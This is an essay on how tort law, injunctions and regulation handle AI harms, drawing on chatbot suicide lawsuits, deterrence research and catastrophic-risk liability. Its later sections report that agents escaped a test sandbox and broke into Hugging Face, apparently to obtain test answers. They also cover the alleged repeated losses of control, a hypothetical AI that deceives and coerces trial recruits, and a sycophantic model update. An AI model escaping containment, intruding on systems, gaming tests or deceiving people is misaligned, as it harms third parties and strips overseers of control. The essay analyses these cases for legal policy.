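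Common law can be unfair to defendants, who may learn exactly what it requires only after being held liable. This concern is weaker for large AI companies, which have lawyers and know that they owe other people reasonable care, even if nobody has spelled out what that means for a chatbot. The delay in clarifying the law matters more to the people who get hurt in the meantime.

If courts applied new rulings only to future harms, they would not help people who have already been harmed. A plaintiff would spend years winning a rule that benefited only other people, and few would bother to sue. A company would also owe nothing under the new rule for earlier injuries, so it would have less reason to prevent them. Retroactivity, the feature of judge-made law that Bentham most disliked, gives companies a reason to be careful before any court has ruled.

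### Careful because of what a court might do

The dog in Bentham's criticism of common law learns that it has done wrong only when it is beaten, but a company can ask its lawyers beforehand. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked readers to imagine a bad man who cares nothing for morality and only wants to know what consequences he will face for his conduct. The law can influence even that man, provided he can predict it.

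Economists' theory of deterrence holds that expected liability affects how carefully people act. A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes will buy any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids, without being told which ones to buy. If the theory is right, the number of judgments is a poor measure of how well the system works, because a company that takes proper care is rarely sued successfully. The small number of AI rulings would then be less worrying than it looks.

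But a company needs something to base its prediction on. When MacPherson bought his Buick, the best prediction was that a carmaker owed nothing to someone who had bought from a dealer, and Buick did not test the wheel. AI companies have even less to go on. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that it is unclear which part of tort law governs AI companions, chatbots used for friendship or romance. It suggests that failing to warn users of the risks might count as an unfair or deceptive practice, but there is no precedent for that either. Yao warns that developers of AI agents could face "radically unpredictable exposure", which might deter them from useful work or drive them to friendlier jurisdictions.

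In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that unclear law can make companies either more or less careful. Suppose a chatbot company can spend nothing, $3 million or $5 million on safety. If a court would certainly demand $3 million, the company pays damages only when it spends less than that. The table compares this with two situations in which the company is unsure what a court will demand. If it expects strict courts, it estimates the chance of being found careless at 100, 70 and 10 percent for the three levels of spending. If it expects lenient courts, or victims who cannot prove their case, it estimates the chance at 20, 10 and 0 percent.

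| Spending on safety | Expected harm | Spending plus harm | Company's cost, clear $3m standard | Company's cost, strict but unclear | Company's cost, lenient and unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m | **$2m** |
| $3m | $4m | **$7m** | **$3m** | $5.8m | $3.4m |
| $5m | $3m | $8m | $5m | **$5.3m** | $5m |

The bold figures are the lowest in each column. Under a clear standard the company spends $3 million, which is also best for everyone together. Under strict but unclear law it overspends to avoid liability, and if it expects to escape liability it spends nothing. An AI company may be in both positions at once, excessively cautious about anything that could end in a child's death and a front-page lawsuit while doing very little about missed diagnoses that no patient could trace to its product.

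### The case for writing the rule first

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of timing. Somebody works out what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before people act, whereas a court works out what a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to make because somebody has to investigate in advance, while a standard takes more work to use because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out what it means each time.

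Suppose it costs $10 million to study how a chatbot should respond to a child who mentions suicide and to write a rule about it. Each company or court that needs the answer would spend $200,000 on lawyers and experts under a general standard, such as a duty of care, but $20,000 under the written rule. If the question comes up ten times, the standard costs $2 million and the rule $10.2 million, so writing the rule would be a waste. If it comes up a thousand times, the standard costs $200 million and the rule $30 million. The two cost the same at about 56 occasions.

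Rules therefore work better for frequent conduct. They also work better for uniform conduct, because a rule with a few categories will fit most cases. If situations vary widely, a rule will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Kaplow also argues that when rules are easy to learn, more people find out what they require and can follow them.

A binding precedent can turn a standard into something like a rule. Once an appeal court has ruled on how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal child, other companies can look up the answer. Case-by-case liability may then require much the same investigation as a regulator would have needed, but the investigation comes later, and everyone who acts before then does so without its findings.

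Chatbots often talk to children in distress, and a handful of models account for most of these conversations, so a rule for this seems worth writing. A standard of reasonable care seems good enough for accidents like the one in which an AI agent signed Sebastian Heyneman up for a sponsorship in Davos. A legislature that tried to foresee such accidents would be writing rules about things that may never happen again.

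Kaplow's argument assumes that someone can find the right answer in advance by spending money on it. Dickinson would say that nobody can. He is probably right about some harms, such as the effect of years of companionship with a machine, which nobody can measure until people have lived through it. But a company or regulator can pose as a suicidal teenager and see what a chatbot says, without anyone getting hurt. Where such a test is available, waiting for a lawsuit adds very little knowledge.

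### When trial and error is safe

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, gives the best general defence of learning from accidents. Wildavsky argued that resilience, which means learning from error and recovering in better shape, usually makes people safer than trying to prevent every harm in advance. People who never take risks learn little about them, and suppressing a danger in one place often moves it to another, where nobody is ready for it.

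Wildavsky did not think this held everywhere. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) he had already distinguished difficulties that people can overcome from a situation in which one slight error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, reacting is not enough. His argument, together with the history of defective products, suggests that trial and error is safe when five conditions hold:

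- Each failure does limited damage.
- Failures are independent, so that one mistake does not occur everywhere at once.
- News of a failure arrives before the activity has spread much further.
- Somebody records the lesson where others can find it.
- Money or repair can make good the loss.

The Buick wheel met most of these conditions. It hurt one man, who recovered enough to sue, and the court's opinion was published in the law reports. The table shows how three kinds of AI compare.

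| Condition | Chatbots | Self-driving cars | Hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited damage | Usually one user, sometimes a death | Usually one crash, sometimes a death | One missed interview |
| Independent failures | No, users share a model | No, a fleet shares its software | Partly, since employers choose their own settings |
| Fast feedback | Slow, and use has spread very quickly | Fast, since a crash is obvious | Very slow, since applicants rarely learn the reason |
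| Recorded lesson | Mostly in company logs | Partly, in public crash reports | Hardly, and often without applicants' ages |
| Loss can be made good | Often, but not a death | Often, but not a death | Largely, with back pay |

AI most clearly breaks the condition that errors be independent. Suppose each of a thousand doctors has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding how two drugs interact. About ten will get it wrong and harm their patients, some of whom will sue while the other 990 doctors are giving good advice. Now suppose all thousand doctors rely on one model, which has the same 1 percent chance of being wrong about the interaction. The average number of patients who get bad advice is unchanged, but there is now a 99 percent chance that there is no accident to learn from and a 1 percent chance that every doctor makes the same mistake. By the time a court hears the first patient's case,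 many of the others will already have had the bad advice, so the ruling cannot protect them.

A shared model also makes repair easier. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, and many complained. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. No malpractice ruling has changed the behaviour of every doctor in the world in a few days. But this repair was quick because the fault was easy to notice, and a chatbot that slowly draws a lonely teenager away from his family produces no wave of complaints.

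Self-driving cars come closest to meeting the conditions, mainly because regulators were watching. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet. The rest of the fleet had the same software, so another car might have done the same thing the next day. A lawsuit would have taken years to force a change, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

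Even repeated use of hiring tools produces very little information about their errors, because a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the software misjudged her. These tools should otherwise suit trial and error, since each loss is small and a court can largely repair it.

### How many injuries come before a ruling

The harm from waiting for a precedent is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose a fault in a chatbot injures two people a month, and an appeal court issues a binding ruling five years after the first injury. If the rate stays the same, 120 people are injured before the ruling. If the yearly total grows by half each year because more people use the product, about 317 are injured.

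| End of year | Injured so far, steady rate | Injured so far, yearly total growing by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 48 | 60 |
| 3 | 72 | 114 |
| 4 | 96 | 195 |
| 5 | 120 | 317 |

If injuries grow by 50 percent a year, the last year before the ruling accounts for about 122 of them, more than the first three years together. A ruling one year earlier would spare 24 people at the steady rate and 122 at the growing one. Growth of 50 percent a year is modest for the industry. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. If the injuries doubled each year, there would be 744 before the ruling.

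These figures assume that the company fixes nothing until the ruling and everything afterwards, which is too pessimistic about the first period and too optimistic about the second. Courts in other states would also be free to disagree with the ruling. Injured people in Mississippi waited fifty years for their courts to follow New York's decision in MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.

Five years is a fair guess at the delay between a harm and a court's ruling on it. MacPherson's accident happened in 1911, and the New York Court of Appeals ruled in 1916. Greenman waited about six years, and the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* gave its verdict more than six years after the crash. Small claims go faster, and Jake Moffatt got a decision about 15 months after his grandmother died. Megan Garcia got a first ruling from a trial judge about 15 months after her son's death.

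AI companies replace their models much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Matthew Raine's son died in April 2025. OpenAI largely replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. The Raines filed their suit nineteen days later, on 26 August.

A ruling about an old model can still be useful if it concerns how the company behaves. A decision that a developer must finish its safety tests before release, or check users' ages, would also apply to the next model, but a decision that one model's replies were defective would not. This is a problem for Schauer's advice that judges should decide early cases narrowly, because the narrowest rulings about AI will usually go out of date first.

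### Changes without a judgment

Companies often change their products long before a case ends. Character.AI is the clearest example among the chatbot makers. On the day Garcia's family sued in October 2024, it introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would ban open-ended conversations for users under 18 from 25 November. Until then, minors would have a daily limit that started at two hours and fell over the following weeks. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the loss at about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users, which is a lot for a start-up to give up. The ban also applied outside the states where families had sued, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the same date for users there.

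It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. The company's statement mentioned news reports, regulators, safety experts and parents, but not the families who were suing it. This omission is weak evidence that the suits didn't matter, because a company facing lawsuits has an obvious reason not to credit them for a safety change. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) credited both lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about chatbots and children, as Fortune (2025) reported, and two senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The timing also fits the idea that the suits mattered, since the ban came five months after Judge Conway let Garcia's case proceed and about two months before the settlement. But the lawsuits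 also produced much of the news coverage and political attention, so it may be impossible even in principle to separate their effects.

OpenAI made a similar change while facing the Raine suit, revising how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users*. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that both companies added safety features after the suits began.

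These changes came years sooner than any binding ruling could have, which is good evidence for the deterrence theory but weaker evidence of learning. Nobody outside the company knows whether a total ban was necessary, or whether a better design would have kept teenagers safe on the app. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban but asked how the company would know who was under 18. Character.AI's chief executive hoped the move would raise the bar for everybody else, but other companies are free to ignore it because no court has said that a careful company would do the same.

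Makers of medical devices offer a better test of whether companies learn from lawsuits against other companies. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined records of product liability suits with records of new products from leading device firms. After a suit, both the sued company and others selling the same category of device introduced fewer new products. The effect did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not slow their patenting. So companies do respond to competitors' lawsuits, but whether this protects or harms patients depends on whether the missing devices would have been dangerous.

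Liability can also change conduct when the law favors the defendant. In the late 1980s, jaw implants containing a DuPont polymer began to harm patients. When the implant maker went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which won most of the cases but had to pay to defend them. Suppliers became reluctant to sell materials for implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that the increased risk to suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants, but not in polymers. A company that supplies a language model to hundreds of app makers is in a similar position, and Conway's willingness to treat Google as a component manufacturer may worry it even if Google would eventually have won.

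### Whether liability makes people safer

Researchers have studied how liability affects safety for decades, mostly by looking at what happens when a legislature reduces it. If deterrence works, care should get worse when a state caps the damages that injured patients can recover. In *Does Tort Deter?*, Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) examined the main reviews of this research, which covered medical malpractice, car accidents, defective products, pollution, workplace injuries and the liability of company directors. They found conclusive evidence of deterrence only for directors. In the other areas, they say, nobody knows whether liability deters harm.

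Medicine has the most evidence. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. But among 12 studies of measures such as patient safety and satisfaction, five found a link in at least some of their analyses, while seven found none.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, reached a more encouraging result. They found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped damages for non-economic losses, such as pain. An earlier version, whose abstract Public Citizen published, compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, and found that patient safety generally fell after the caps. The design is reasonable, but five states that acted at nearly the same time are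 a small sample, and Mello and colleagues' review suggests that other researchers have often looked for such effects without finding them.

Under no-fault car insurance, a driver's own insurer pays and the driver who caused the crash is at least partly protected from being sued. Six studies found between 2 and 15 percent more fatal accidents under such systems, and five found no effect. Research on company directors better supports the theory that the threat of being sued deters harm. When insurance protects directors from shareholders' suits, their companies overpay for acquisitions and have to correct their published earnings more often.

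AI companies may be more like directors than drivers because, unlike most drivers, they take legal advice before big decisions. But the studies of directors measured investors' financial losses, and a company that is careful with its finances may be less careful with its users.

The results may be weak partly because liability is so unlikely. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that only 2 to 3 percent of patients who suffer from negligence file a claim, and that only half of claimants receive money. A negligent doctor therefore has little more than a 1 percent chance of paying for any one injury. Studies of crime suggest that punishment starts to deter only when its probability reaches 25 to 40 percent, depending on the offence. Crime differs from carelessness, but the gap is very large. In a laboratory game in which students could claim damages from one another, compensation kept cooperation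 from breaking down only when claims were likely enough to succeed or when damages were three times the usual amount.

Liability also has to fall on the right people. In about a quarter of malpractice claims, the outcome is unrelated to whether the doctor was at fault. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial about the review by Mello and colleagues, calls this a signal-and-noise problem, because doctors will not become more careful unless they believe that good care keeps them out of court. One comparison found that doctors in Texas feared lawsuits far more than doctors in Denmark and practised much more defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. The Texas doctors also knew less about their own country's law. The AI equivalent of defensive medicine would be a chatbot that gives out a crisis line number whenever a user says he is tired.

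The content of the law may matter more than the size of damages awards. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital discharge records to compare several kinds of malpractice reform. Caps on damages had no detectable effect on quality. Treatment seemed to improve in states that changed their legal standard to require better care than local doctors had been giving. It did not get worse in states that relaxed their standard, perhaps because doctors rarely abandon good habits. If the same holds for AI, a court could do more good by stating what a careful developer must do than by awarding larger damages.

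## Harms too large to compensate, and legal action before harm occurs

Researchers have mostly tested whether liability deters harms that a defendant or its insurer can pay for, such as botched operations and car crashes. AI could cause much larger harms. Ramakrishnan is concerned about models that help somebody create a biological weapon, that attack critical infrastructure and kill thousands of people, or that evade human control. The first lawsuit over such a disaster would come after most of the damage, so the ruling could only help prevent a second one. The value of liability for these harms therefore depends almost entirely on whether the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful.

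### When the damages exceed what the company owns

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. It can lose no more than it owns, so any harm beyond that costs it nothing. If a developer worth $50 billion has a new model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $50 million, or 5 percent of the expected harm.

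| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | What the developer expects to pay | Share it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $10m | $10m | 100% |
| $100bn | $100m | $50m | 50% |
| $1tn | $1bn | $50m | 5% |
| $5tn | $5bn | $50m | 1% |

Suppose the developer could halve the risk of the $1 trillion disaster for $200 million. That would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million, so it would have no financial reason to do so.

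Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this problem worse than negligence does. Under strict liability, a developer that would go bankrupt either way has no reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $5 trillion, and will release its model in whichever way earns more. Under negligence, it might pay no damages if it persuades a jury that it was careful. In his fuller example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a disaster would cost $200 billion. The table shows its choices, assuming that under negligence it pays no damages if it buys at least the safety programme the court requires.

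| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Programme plus expected harm | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost if court requires "advanced" | Company's cost if court requires "comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | **$60m** | $60m | **$60m** |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m | **$50m** | $75m |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | **$400m** | $205m | $200m | $200m |

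The bold figures are the lowest in each column. Strict liability leads the company to buy the basic programme. Negligence leads it to buy the advanced one if it expects a court to accept that as enough. But if it expects the court to insist on the comprehensive programme, which is by far the best for society as a whole, it buys the basic one, because the comprehensive one would cost $190 million more and save it only $50 million in expected damages. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, but on his figures the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one. The people who run the company would also lose their jobs and reputations in a disaster, so they might be more careful than these figures suggest.

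Liability can even make a company in trouble more reckless. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. Suppose the $50 billion developer has already caused $80 billion of harm and expects to lose in court. It could stake $20 billion on rushing out a more powerful model, with a 10 percent chance of gaining $100 billion. On average this bet loses $8 billion. But the shareholders would lose everything without the bet, so they are no worse off if it fails, and they keep $70 billion if it succeeds. The bet lowers the victims' expected compensation from $50 billion to $35 billion. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because AI companies are already racing to build superhuman systems, and a desperate one might race faster.

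Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for defendants who cannot pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear plants to carry it, and their insurance and an industry pool together now cover roughly $16 billion per accident. That is only 1.6 percent of a $1 trillion harm, and the arrangement required a statute.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that has not happened

Gabriel Weil, who wants strict liability for advanced AI, has proposed a remedy that courts could in principle apply themselves. Some risks are uninsurable because neither a company nor its insurer could pay if the worst happened. Weil would add punitive damages for such a risk when the same kind of failure causes a smaller injury that the company can afford. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people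 into joining, and some fall ill. Their injuries are ordinary, but a system that does this might do something far worse when given a bigger task.

A court would calculate these punitive damages much like the damages multiplier for companies that usually escape liability. It would divide the expected harm that the company could never pay for by the chance of a smaller injury from the same flaw. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It could not pay for $950 billion of that harm, so the expected unpaid harm is $950 million. If the same flaw has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $10 million accident, the court would add $9.5 billion in punitive damages to that case. A 1-in-10 chance of paying $9.5 billion has an expected cost of $950 million, which equals the expected harm that ordinary liability leaves out.

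This idea is ingenious because it would make a company treat every small loss of control as a very expensive event. But it depends on a small accident happening first and on the injured person suing. If the small accident has less than about a 1 in 50 chance of happening, the formula produces a sum larger than the company is worth, and the judgment-proof problem returns.

The plaintiff must also show that her injury and the feared disaster have the same source, and someone has to estimate the chance of the disaster. If the jury thinks that chance is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages fall from $9.5 billion to $950 million. There may be no evidence that would let a jury determine which figure is right.

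The Constitution is probably the largest obstacle. The US Supreme Court rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and an award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times. At ten times, the punitive damages would be $100 million, and the developer's expected payment would fall from $950 million to $10 million. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the justices allowed a court to weigh the harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), they explained that this meant harm to the plaintiff, not to strangers, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the case.

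Weil also argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that no precaution would remove, because a court cannot name a precaution the defendant failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that releasing a model at all was negligent. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court likewise held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

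Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts would extend the existing strict-liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, to AI developers. Courts generally apply the rule to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them, and they hesitate to call an activity abnormal once it is common. Deciding which abilities make a model abnormally dangerous would also be hard. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably qualifies, but a model that only finds weaknesses in software is a less clear case.

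### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no other effect on its customers' models, data or applications. OpenAI has told investigators that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

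This incident was close to a near miss, a failure that could have caused great harm but caused little, so it seems a good test of Weil's proposal. The link to a larger danger is unusually clear, because agents that can enter one company's servers without permission might enter a hospital's. But there is no lawsuit in which a court could add the punitive damages Weil proposes. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued by early October. If it did sue and proved $1 million in costs, a ten-to-one limit would cap punitive damages at $10 million.

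The common law may not give Hugging Face a good claim. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability does not cover a model that escapes from a company's own tests, because nobody has sold it. Trespass may not help either. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer or interfere with its working. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law gives no remedy when a model repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, even if the owner spends heavily on protection. He would have courts fill this gap by borrowing from the anti-hacking statutes, which suggests that existing common law is not enough by itself.

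Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, asking for a court order but no damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its own rogue systems. LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute and on AB 316, a state law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

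To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it suffered a loss of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group counts as its loss the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. This argument has some support, because in 2023 the state's highest court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna. OpenAI calls LASST's case "completely without merit".

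### What California claims and wants

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, by contrast, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known flaws, without the protections it builds into released models, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

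Bonta's first legal theory is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. His second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. A nuisance claim does not need a victim who has lost money, so it suits near misses and harm spread thinly across many people. But it is unclear how broadly courts will apply it. In 2017 a California appeal court let local governments use it against companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to let the state use it against an opioid maker.

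OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company may well be right that other laboratories share the problem, but that is a better argument for a rule covering every laboratory than against ordering changes at OpenAI.

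Bonta wants court orders to stop the practices and remove the nuisance, the return of any money improperly obtained, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000, which is trivial to OpenAI. If the judge counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. The penalties might deter a great deal or not at all, depending on how the judge counts violations, so the orders could matter more.

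### Court orders before anyone gets hurt

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys can face fines or prison for contempt of court. Judges have long granted injunctions against harm that has not yet happened. English lawyers call these *quia timet* orders, Latin for "because he fears".

In the 1970s, a mining company called Reserve was dumping about 67,000 tons of rock waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied nearby cities with drinking water. Some of the waste was fibres resembling asbestos, but nobody had proved that the fibres in the water had made anyone ill. In 1974 a federal judge ordered the plant to close, but the appeal court suspended his order within days. In 1975 the appeal court ruled that the discharge raised a reasonable medical concern and that Reserve must stop, but gave it a reasonable time to build a disposal site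 on land. The court acted on a risk alone, but it relied on federal pollution statutes, and the dumping continued until 1980.

Plaintiffs who want an order before trial (a preliminary injunction) face a stricter test. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in federal court must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe does not meet that test, so a preliminary injunction is hardest to get for the risks where damages work worst. California can partly avoid this difficulty by pointing to the 80 incidents, since another small loss of control looks likely. An order that prevented small incidents would presumably make a large one less likely too.

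Judges also weigh what an order would cost. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court found that a cement plant's dust was a nuisance to its neighbours. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and the neighbours' losses came to $185,000, so the court let it keep operating if it paid them. A judge asked to halt work on a model worth billions, because of a disaster that might never happen, would be much more reluctant to do so.

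A plaintiff must also be entitled to seek an order preventing future harm. Los Angeles police choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but could not get an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police would probably choke him again. A user whom a chatbot has already harmed could face the same objection in federal court. States suing in their own courts mostly avoid it, and two have tried to get such orders. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General asked for an order ending OpenAI's alleged misconduct in the state, and he also seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 28 September Florida also asked for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reports.

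An injunction must also tell the defendant clearly what it may not do. LASST wants a ban on OpenAI "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents, which is already illegal. The ban might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI did learn of it days later. An order that required particular tests, barriers and alarms would do more good, but a judge doesn't have a regulator's staff and would need experts to write the order and somebody to check compliance for years. The order would also bind only OpenAI, and not rivals with the same weaknesses.

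### Guidance without a case

Lawyers can also explain how the law applies to AI without waiting for a dispute. In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does this. The group is industry-led, supported by the Ministry of Justice, and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the country's senior civil judge. It published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026 and the final version on 7 July, according to Fountain Court (2026), the chambers of one of the statement's drafters. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the position hardly changed between the two, though the final version includes more on duties that a company cannot discharge by delegating the work.

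The taskforce concludes, much as Dickinson does for America, that existing law can deal with most AI disputes. Who pays depends first on the parties' contracts. Outside a contract, it depends mostly on negligence and on who controlled the risk, according to Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech*. Professionals can be liable for relying on AI carelessly or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

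Parts of the statement are less favourable to victims. Britain's strict-liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers physical injury from defective products, but Hausfeld reads the taskforce as thinking that it probably does not cover software alone, cloud services or foundation models. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* explains that claims for purely financial loss usually require a special relationship between the parties, which generally means a contract. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain. An unusual disaster may be easier to call unforeseeable, although companies that have publicly warned of catastrophe for years would find this awkward to argue.

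The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but it could influence courts quickly. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, writes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Its 2019 statement argued that cryptoassets can be property, and within weeks a High Court judge adopted that reasoning in a case about a Bitcoin ransom. Such statements avoid Bentham's complaint about the dog, because companies can read them before anyone sues. But the taskforce describes existing law and takes no view on reform, so it cannot fix the gaps it finds.

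The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, has had even more influence. Its Restatements summarise the common law on a subject, and courts often adopt them. The best example is strict product liability, which the California Supreme Court adopted in *Greenman* in 1963. The institute put a similar rule into its Restatement of torts in 1965, as section 402A. State after state then adopted the section, which is a large part of why strict liability spread so quickly. The drafters were leading the courts as much as summarising their decisions, since they began with a rule for food, extended it to products for intimate bodily use, and only then applied it to all products.

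In 2024 the institute began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. It chose to write Principles, which recommend rules to courts, legislatures and agencies, rather than a Restatement, which needs a body of decisions to restate. The ALI Adviser, the institute's blog, has published a summary of Ramakrishnan's article under the project's heading. If the Principles adopt something like his malfunction doctrine, a judge could apply it in the first case where it mattered. Such guidance can make liability clearer and faster, but a company still cannot pay more than it owns.

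### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when society should rely on lawsuits and when on rules made in advance. He considered whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability usually does well on knowledge and running costs, because companies tend to know their products best and courts spend money only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect every company. Regulation does better when companies cannot pay or are unlikely to be sued.

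| Factor | Ordinary chatbot injuries | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Favours liability, since companies hold the logs | Mixed: companies know most, but have reasons not to look |
| Ability to pay | Favours liability for large companies, less so for start-ups | Strongly favours regulation |
| Chance of escaping suit | Favours regulation where harm is small or hard to prove | Favours regulation, especially if anyone can download the model |
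| Administrative cost | Favours liability | Favours liability, but the cost is small beside the stakes |

The cost of regulating matters much less when the potential harm is catastrophic. Suppose a regulator spent $100 million a year supervising the $50 billion developer, and this supervision cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. But it would be hard to justify even one inspector's salary to prevent an unwanted sponsorship in Davos.

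Shavell thought society could use both regulation and liability. A regulator that knows less than the companies will set a rule too lax for the most dangerous of them, and liability gives those companies a reason to do more than the rule requires. He therefore argued that complying with regulations should not by itself excuse a company from paying for the harm it causes.

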